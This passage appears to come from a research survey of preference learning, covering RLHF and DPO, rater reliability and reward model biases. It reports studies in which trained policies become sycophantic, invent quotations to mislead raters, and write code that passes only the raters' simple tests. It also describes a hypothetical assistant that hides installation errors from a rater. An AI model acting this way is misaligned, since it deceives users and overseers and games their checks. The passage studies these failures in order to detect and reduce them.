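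Their remedy is to split the comparisons into separate parts and train a policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. To combine the policies, they put the probabilities on a common scale, take the lowest one for each response, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If one policy has drifted towards a strange response and the others haven't, the combined policy will rarely write it. With enough parts, win rates rose and then levelled off, while those of ordinary DPO dropped. At their best, the combined policies beat their starting models 76% of the time for a Llama model and 87% for a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier remedies.

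The proof that this works covers only finitely many prompts and responses, and the amount of data it requires grows with the number of both, so the evidence for language models comes from experiments. The method also slows text generation, and splitting the data too finely hurts because each policy then learns from fewer comparisons.

He and colleagues instead add the policy's own new responses to DPO training and use the implied reward to score them. In their tests, this outperformed DPO and several forms of RLHF. Their method also restores a step that DPO had removed, in which a model scores outputs that no person has seen, but now the policy itself does the scoring.

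### Why a separate reward model often does better

In theory, a reward model shouldn't help, since it can't add to the information in the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that methods with and without a reward model produce the same policy under ideal conditions. These include perfect training, and a reward model and policy that can represent the same set of rewards.

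They then compared both on Reddit summaries. The policy and reward model started from the same model and learned from the same comparisons. In the version with a reward model, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions used the same training method and differed only in the pairs. According to GPT-4o, the version with a reward model won more often, by a fairly steady 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data. This procedure also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human judgements.

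On-policy data, meaning outputs the policy has just written, can't fully explain the gap, because the labels on those outputs came from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. Extra examples don't seem to explain it by making the training problem easier to solve, since the win rate hardly changed when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts. The KL penalty doesn't explain it either, because both versions used the same one.

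They favour the idea that judging text is easier for models than writing it, as it often is for people. If so, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to train a simple judge but not a good writer. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that some simple judge would rate best, while DPO searches among all policies. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

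If the idea is right, the advantage should also vanish when producing a good answer is as easy as judging one. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, the reward model added about one percentage point at most. It added nothing when quality was measured by how many words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human-written one. To judge by this measure, a model must have learned the human-written summary, and then it can also write that summary out.

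Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute this explanation. They trained models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, a policy's implied reward picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, yet the policy couldn't produce a single correct route.

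Their explanation is that the implied reward depends more on exact wording than a separate reward model does. Raising the probability of one sentence may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, whereas a separate reward model works from an internal representation in which the two can be close together. In their tests, implied rewards did worse on paraphrased and translated responses, but as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. This could also account for Swamy and colleagues' two exceptions, since two words leave little room for paraphrase and a measure that counts shared words rewards exact wording. The explanation is still less well established than the finding that a separate reward model does better on summaries.

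Some of the advantage remains without any on-policy data. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, trained a separate preference model and used its predictions to soften the labels for DPO. For example, where the data record only that a rater chose response A, the policy might also learn that A had a 73% chance of being preferred. The results were close to those from repeatedly generating and labelling new responses, and training took about 42% less time.

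Fresh comparisons can also help without a reward model, though apparently less than with one. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried several ways of updating a policy directly as new choices came in from their simulated raters. The best of these did better than offline RLHF, which collects all its comparisons from the starting model, but much worse than their online algorithm with a reward model. The team had put a lot of work into tuning that algorithm, so a better direct method may still exist.

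### Where DPO does well

DPO is much simpler to run because developers don't have to train a reward model, keep it in memory or generate text during training. Rafailov and colleagues did almost no tuning of DPO in their 2023 experiments, yet GPT-4 preferred its summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of their judgements. Those models had at most 6 billion parameters, and results elsewhere have been less favourable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, reports a dialogue test in which PPO did better.

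Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data, DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy can represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can't represent the true reward. They give the example of InstructGPT, whose reward model had 6 billion parameters and whose largest policy had 175 billion. If only the policy falls short, RLHF does at least as well as DPO.

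With limited data, RLHF can need far fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed an example in which the reward depends on only k of a response's d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can reduce the error to roughly k · log(d)/n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and about 69/n, ignoring constants.

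The quality and origin of the data also matter. In He and colleagues' dialogue test, DPO had the higher win rate as long as both policies stayed close to the reference policy, where the labelled responses still resembled what the policy would write. Similarly, when Swamy and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between summaries written by the starting policy, DPO on those comparisons did about as well as a round of training on a reward model's labels from the same starting point. A further round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy, so a developer who starts with DPO for its low cost can later train a reward model on the same comparisons.

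## How reliable are the human judgements that the reward model copies?

RLHF and DPO both treat a rater's choice as evidence of which output is better. Suppose raters compare two answers to a question about a drug's side effects. Their choices can mislead in four ways:

- A rater misreads a sentence or presses the wrong key (random error).
- Most raters favour the more confident answer, whether or not it is right (shared bias).
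- One answer cites a trial that never took place, and nobody has time to look it up (inability to check).
- Some raters want one line and others want every detail, and neither group is mistaken (real disagreement).

Collecting more judgements averages out only random errors. If each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three raters is right 78% of the time, and the majority of 101 is almost always right. But if a shared bias leads 60% of raters to the worse answer, a majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Extra raters also don't help if they all lack the fact needed to judge the answers. When people have real differences in preference, more data measures the split more precisely, but someone still has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

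A reward model averages over raters' choices in much the same way even if only one rater judges each pair, because it learns from many similar pairs. If raters pick the worse answer by mistake in a fifth of those pairs, the better answer still wins 80% of the time and gets the higher score.

### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while held-out raters, who supplied none of it, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made mistakes independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 84% of the time.

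Agreement between raters doesn't prove on its own that their judgements are accurate, because raters who share a bias can agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement doesn't always mean that someone is wrong either, since raters may have different tastes. But the rate at which raters agree is a benchmark for the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters they had learned from and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group, which is about as well as one rater's choices predicted another's.

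In the 2020 summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time on comparisons that several raters had judged. Taking the majority of three raters raised this to 77%. If the disagreements came from independent mistakes, the majority would be expected to agree about 78% of the time. But personal differences in taste would average out in the same way, so we can't tell from the gain whether mistakes or taste caused the disagreements.

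Another of their results suggests that oversights caused much of the disagreement. Two researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed with each other. Discussion brings up details that one person missed, though it can also make people give in.

The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning. This is awkward for developers who want on-policy data, because raters may agree least when choosing between two outputs of the current policy.

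Stiennon and colleagues still usually asked only one rater about each pair, since three judgements of one pair cost as much as judgements of three different pairs. Raters marked their confidence on a nine-point scale, and the researchers worked out, for each rater, the confidence level above which they expected the rater to agree with them 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful than the others, but removing them generally made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either. This makes sense if the errors in the low-confidence labels were mostly random, because labels that are right 60% of the time still move the model towards the right answer on average.

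Training raters can also remove some shared biases. In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving raters paid practice, immediate feedback on some comparisons and a shared chat room. They also had raters write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. On one set of comparisons, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. But this training teaches raters the researchers' standard, so it can't remove a bias that the researchers share.

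### Agreeing with the user

The shared bias that has drawn the most attention is sycophancy, or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for it in 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They used GPT-4 to mark how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these marks.

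It predicted 71% of the raters' choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Whether a response matched the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

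Sharma and colleagues also assembled 266 common misconceptions and three kinds of reply to each: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The endorsements were the best of 4,096 attempts, as scored by a reward model. A different reward model, the one Anthropic used to train its Claude 2 assistant, scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

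Five crowd-workers compared each correction of a misconception, given with an explanation, with a response that endorsed the misconception. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. These workers weren't the users who held the mistaken beliefs, and they had no internet access, so their wrong choices seem to come more from an inability to check the claims than from a liking for flattery.

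Training can turn a mild bias in the comparisons into a large one in the policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove when this happens in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. When training changes the policy only slightly, the policy endorses false beliefs more often if endorsements score higher on average than corrections. With a larger change, the highest scores count for more, so a few endorsements with extreme scores can be enough to cause this increase.

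For example, suppose the reference policy endorses a user's false claim in 20% of its responses, and raters prefer an endorsement to a correction 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5 points. With β at 0.25, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of an endorsement by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, which raises the share of endorsements from 20% to 65%. If the reference policy had endorsed the claim only 1% of the time, the share would have risen to only 7%.

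Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that such gaps in reward were common and that the policy's behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the reference policy's level.

Rater bias probably explains only part of models' sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models at successive stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, but every model with later training sometimes did. That later training includes imitating demonstrations as well as learning from preferences. When the user's objection named an alternative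 answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

It is also unclear how closely these measurements match what people would call sycophantic. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) that researchers haven't tested how people perceive the responses.

### When raters can't check

If raters can't tell whether an answer is right, they have to judge how convincing it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether training would teach models to exploit this, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

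Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students with programming experience judged the code. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more when they judged correctly. They were not told whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on earlier judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For the code, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Raters in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

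After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, although the outputs were hardly more often correct. The wrong outputs had become more convincing:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after RLHF | Judgements that raters got wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
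| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Less effort doesn't explain the drop, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained policy invented quotations and statistics that raters found persuasive, whereas the earlier model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical. One of the trained policy's programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%.

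These numbers probably overstate what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the study's code. In the question-answering task, the reward models were not given the passage, and the policy received a version so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, by GPT-4o's estimate. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, which left persuasion as the main thing to learn. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

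Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with general chatbot preferences. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's team that they had deliberately limited the reward models' information, because human judges often have limited information too.

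The critics accept that training on human feedback gives a policy an incentive to mislead. Their result suggests that this incentive has less effect when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model has the information needed to recognise it. The original experiment is better evidence of what happens when neither condition holds.

Raters may also see too little of what a system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can install the software normally or add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and a fully informed rater would give 6 points for a success, −5 for a visible failure, −6 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt.

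A normal installation is then worth 0.5 points on average, and one with hidden errors is worth 0. When an installation with hidden errors fails, the log is silent, and the rater can't tell whether it failed or the assistant never tried. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 10%, the silent log looks worth −0.6. Hiding errors then looks worth (6 − 0.6)/2 = 2.7 points, so training favours it over the normal installation. Hiding errors looks better unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

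Lang and colleagues prove a result for raters who see only part of what happened but always see the same thing in the same situation. They assume unlimited comparisons and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, based on what they believe happened. Suppose training produces the policy that looks best to raters, and the truly best policy looks worse. Compared with the truly best policy, the trained one must lead raters to overestimate it more, or give up real value to avoid being underestimated, or both. For example, an assistant gives up value if it fills the log with details nobody wants so that a suspicious rater can see the installation worked. The result also applies to DPO.

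Collecting more comparisons of the logs won't solve this. A successful installation leaves the same log with or without the command that hides errors, so we can't tell from raters' choices how they value each case separately. In four toy tests, Lang and colleagues fitted the reward model in a way that accounted for what a simulated rater could see. Their method produced the best policy in three of the tests, while the standard method failed in all four. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, and the method requires knowing what the rater believes, which is much harder with real people.

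Developers can also let raters check answers more thoroughly. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers in Wen and colleagues' reading task, so people could answer the questions if they had enough time. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few expensive judgements based on full information with many cheap ones.

Language models can also help raters, as they did for Skywork-Reward-V2's annotators. They can criticise an output, write tests for it or debate its merits. But according to Wen and colleagues, most studies of such help hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. The programmers in their own study could run the code, yet they approved nearly half of the wrong programs that the policy wrote after RLHF. A tool is therefore of limited use if the policy has learned to pass the checks that people usually make with it.

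### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer, A, and 40% always prefer a gentle one, B. The Bradley-Terry model would then score A higher than B by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A 60% of the time, so you can't tell from the scores that there are two groups.

Training can then widen the split. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and β is 0.1, the best policy favours A by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1. The 40% of people who prefer B would then get A 98% of the time. If β were 1, the policy would reproduce the 60 to 40 split.

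Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show in *Distributional Preference Learning* that fitting a single reward model to comparisons from many raters amounts to combining their preferences by a voting rule called the Borda count. This rule ranks answers by the share of raters who prefer each one to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. With unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often, the reward model ranks the answers in the same order.

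The Borda count can rank an answer second even though it would win every head-to-head vote. Suppose there is a third answer, C, and the 60% rank the answers A, B, C, while the 40% rank them B, C, A. A then beats both B and C by 60 to 40. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average share of the vote is 70%, compared with 60% for A and 20% for C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model gives B a score of 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. The reward model therefore predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, when 60% actually choose A.

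With only A and B in the data, A would have won. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, changed the winner, so developers influence the result when they choose which outputs to compare. Raters can also influence it by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, A would win again. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes Borda-like voting as a common feature of RLHF. It also notes that the comparison with elections is limited, because an election has separate candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of related outputs and changes as the data comes in.

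Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of value from seeing this information and 20% gain 10. Showing it adds an average of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of users would choose the answer without it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone, and they warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

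They propose fitting a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. The range should be wide where raters disagree, and a cautious developer can train on its low end. They tested this on Anthropic comparisons that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labelling which criterion had been used. They then ran the reward models on pairs of replies to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

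A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these prompts. A model that fitted a range of scores preferred it for 13.4% when the researchers used the low end of the range. This model correctly predicted which of two harmless answers raters found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The improvement on harmful replies came from using the low end, because the same model preferred the harmful reply for 32.1% of the prompts when the researchers used the middle of the range. The test covered only the reward models' choices between ready-made replies, not the behaviour of a policy trained on their scores.

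### Who the raters are

An accurate record of raters' preferences may still be a poor guide to what other people want. OpenAI hired InstructGPT's raters through the freelancing platform Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, and chose them partly for how often they agreed with its researchers and how well they recognised sensitive content. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and more than 96% of the training data was in English. Of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey for Stiennon and colleagues' earlier project, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. About 85% had a university degree, and none was 60 or older.

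The held-out raters agreed with each other slightly more than the training raters did, even though OpenAI didn't give them the same screening test, so the test alone doesn't explain the agreement. But both groups came from the same two companies. The reward models were only slightly less accurate on raters they hadn't been trained on, but those raters were also part of OpenAI's own team. Neither result shows how well the reward model would predict the choices of people outside this pool.

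The customers who wrote most of the prompts were a narrow group too. For most of the project, OpenAI took them from a waiting list that started with its own employees. Their prompts didn't reflect the preferences of most people who don't use English, or of people who would be affected by the outputs but never use the system. Contractors also couldn't see where a response would be used, which might be in a chatbot that a business wanted to keep people on its site longer than they would choose to stay.

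Most of the comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, which made it hard to see where the contractors disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that, for text that particularly affects a minority, developers might give more weight to raters from that minority. They also suggest models that different groups could adapt to their own preferences, although one group's model might still affect people outside that group.

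## What errors does the reward model add?

The reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged. The comparisons don't fully determine those scores, even if they contain no mistakes and record exactly how often people prefer one response to another.

### Many scores fit the same comparisons

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward scores, and they can also leave the weights of individual features undetermined. Liu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of a response's features. Fitting the reward model is then a regression on the differences between two responses' features, and the comparisons identify only the combinations of weights that affect the difference in reward. If two features always change together, the comparisons show their combined effect but not the effect of each.

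Take a reward with two features:

r = a · accuracy + b · length

Here length is in hundreds of words. Suppose that in every comparison the better response is one point more accurate and 100 words longer, and that raters choose it 73% of the time. This means the difference in reward is 1, so a + b = 1. Any pair of weights with this sum fits perfectly. The reward model then has to compare an accurate answer with one that is a point less accurate but 200 words longer:

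| Weights | Prediction for the training pairs | Predicted chance that raters prefer the accurate, shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | 73% | 73% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 73% | 12% |
| a = 3, b = −2 | 73% | 99.9% |

If the longer answer is also the more accurate one in every comparison, a reward model can fit the data by scoring either length or accuracy. A few pairs in which the shorter answer was more accurate would help to determine which one raters preferred, whereas even a million more comparisons of the same kind wouldn't.

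In real data, features seldom correlate this neatly, but there are far more of them. A language model such as LLaMA 7B represents a response with 4,096 numbers, and training the reward model also changes the billions of parameters that produce those numbers. Many reward models would fit the data well, and the one that training produces depends partly on where training started.

### Features that go with preference

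Length is the best-known feature of this kind. A longer answer is often better because it contains more of what the user needs, so even perfect labels will favour length to some extent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) found that preferred responses were only slightly longer in a large public dataset of Anthropic comparisons, averaging 956 characters against 940 for rejected ones. In most pairs, the two responses were about equally long.

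*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how length affects five reward models. For each school maths problem in a set, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias would score the correct answer above the wrong one as often with the padding as without it.

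None of the five managed this. The oldest, built on the small language model DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models tended to score the confident one higher, although the hedged one is less misleading. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

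Their remedy works inside the reward model. Just before the last layer, a reward model has turned the prompt and response into a list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over the padded correct answers, did the same for the concise ones, and took the difference, scaled to length 1, as the direction p that stands for verbosity. They then removed that component before the last layer calculated the score:

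h′ = h − (p · h) p

This narrowed the gap between long and short answers without making the models less accurate, and a similar correction reduced the penalty for hedging. The method didn't work for sycophancy or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models, apparently because no single direction captures them. Fein and colleagues warn that these features overlap with quality and with one another, so correcting one can redirect a bias instead of removing it.

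A reward model can also favor features that are less obvious to check than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, which the policy then exploited until training collapsed. The paper presents this as a single illustrated case and doesn't trace it to the data. Raters may have preferred polite refusals and corrected mistakes, which often include apologies, but that is a guess.

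Developers can also search for features nobody thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, showed a language model responses with their scores and had it suggest features that might explain the high scores. Other language models then rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward model's score on average but an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, preferred the version without it. The most promising features went through further rounds of variation.

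The researchers tried this on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, then the top model on a leading benchmark. Of 17 suspected biases, 10 held up on new prompts. In a search that began with a single typo, they found that the model often scored text higher when it had extra spaces between words. A more worrying bias appeared when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with these details only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 2.52-point lead means that 93% of raters would be expected to choose that version. The judge was an AI model, so this doesn't directly measure what people want, though few people would want invented facts or extra spaces.

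Some biases also depend on the topic. The same reward model favoured lists when users asked for how-to guides, but not across a broad mix of prompts. A developer who checks only the average over all prompts could miss such a bias.

### What comes from pretraining

A reward model for text could hardly evaluate text without what it learned earlier as a language model. But that earlier training also leaves it with biases that did not come from the raters.

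In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in ten open reward models. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Google's Gemma 2 scored about 256,000 tokens each, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 scored about 128,000.

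Two models from the same developer gave quite different scores. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to words like "love", "wonder" and "hope", and its lowest to slurs and words for violence. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest, also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly, and gave its lowest scores mostly to code fragments.

The Llama-based model gave its second-lowest score to "homosexuals". The word scored below almost every piece of stray code, so the oddness of naming any group of people in answer to this question doesn't explain the score. The researchers think such words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses, so the reward model learned to mark down the word itself. If so, this is another feature that is only correlated with preference, and the reward model learned it from the comparisons.

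Other patterns suggest that some errors come from pretraining. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". A word's frequency has little to do with whether it is a good answer, but it strongly affects the predictions a language model learns to make in pretraining.

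The evidence that "love" and "freedom" came from the base models was weaker in this first study. Much of the similarity between reward models tracked their leaderboard positions, and the base model accounted for only a little more. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the idea more directly. They used psychologists' word lists for two kinds of value: agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("friends", "family"). They compared how ten reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

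For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, and the two groups had a lot in common. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

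The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama gave these words before any training on preferences or instructions. The researchers also used the idea behind DPO, that the difference between two policies implies a reward, to work out which reward would turn a small Gemma chat model into a small Llama one. After they weighted the results to discount words that neither model would use, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just ahead of a formatting symbol.

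Finally, they trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. On a dataset of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. Experiments with up to 106,000 comparisons from another source suggested that removing most of the gap takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. That wasn't enough when one of the models was based on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons. However, their training included a step meant to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

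One-word answers differ greatly from the responses that reward models normally score, and nobody knows whether raters would rank love above freedom. But when two reward models trained on the same choices disagree, those choices can't explain the disagreement. Pretraining then affects the policy through both the reward model and the reference policy.

### Calibration at high scores

A reward model is well calibrated if the probabilities it predicts match how often raters make those choices. For example, among pairs where it predicts a 73% chance that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response, they should choose that response about 73% of the time.

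In early Anthropic work with the eight-step rating form, published in 2022, researchers found that the reward model's calibration got worse as scores rose. They attributed this to having few comparisons between two very good responses. A high score is therefore largely an extrapolation from comparisons of weaker responses.

For example, suppose the reward model scores two excellent responses 4 and 5, which predicts that raters will choose the second 73% of the time. If they actually choose it 55% of the time, the gap should have been 0.2 points, so the reward model has exaggerated it fivefold. Errors like this matter more as reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common.

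### How developers test reward models

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. This test catches a model that has only memorised its training data, but it is much worse at catching the errors described above, because held-out comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same coincidences. For example, all four sets of weights in the first table would be equally accurate.

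Relying on length can make a reward model more accurate. When Oprea and Bâra gave one the length of each response as an extra input, its accuracy rose from 72% to 75%.

Benchmarks use comparisons from elsewhere. RewardBench, the first one made for reward models, contains pairs of responses on chat, safety and reasoning, and became the standard. But high scores on it turned out to mean less than they seemed to. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer tests. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the other tests sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes hardly changed. Four of the models show how uneven the pattern is:

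| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 64.8 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 57.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
| Skywork (first generation), 8 billion | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| LDL-Reward, 27 billion | 95.0 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 63.9 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6 billion | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 67.6 |

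The first-generation Skywork model scores four points higher than OffsetBias on RewardBench but almost seven points lower on RM-Bench, which tests whether changes in style mislead a reward model. The smallest of the four models has the lowest RewardBench score but does best on five of the other six tests.

Skywork stood to benefit from this conclusion, because it was introducing its own new models, trained on pairs that people and AI models had labelled together. But it also cites several earlier studies that found RewardBench scores to be a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness in practice, including some that found higher scores went with worse results. One likely reason for the stagnation is that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

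RewardBench 2 is harder than the first version because a reward model has to pick the best of several responses, some of them very similar, and some tests also set requirements for the gap between scores. Eight older open models that scored between 89 and 95 on the first version scored between 56 and 77 on the second. The figures aren't directly comparable, since guessing the better of two responses is easier than guessing the best of several, but the new test clearly leaves more room to tell good models apart. It still misses some flaws, as the reward model in first place on RewardBench 2 was the one that Wang and colleagues found rewarding triple spaces and invented details.

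### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin and colleagues prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly may be of little use in training. Besides accuracy, training depends on how widely the scores vary across the responses that the policy itself writes. If the scores are nearly equal, small changes to the policy can raise its score only slightly, so both the score and the true quality of its responses rise slowly.

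Suppose a policy gives either a right or a wrong answer to each prompt, each with a probability p of 50%. As training raises the log-odds of the right answer, the average reward increases at a rate of

p · (1 − p) · (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

One reward model always scores the right answer higher, but only by 0.02 points, so it pushes the policy towards the right answer with a strength of 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. Another scores the wrong answer higher on one prompt in ten, but the gap between its scores is always 1 point. Its average push towards the right answer is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.2, which is 40 times as strong.

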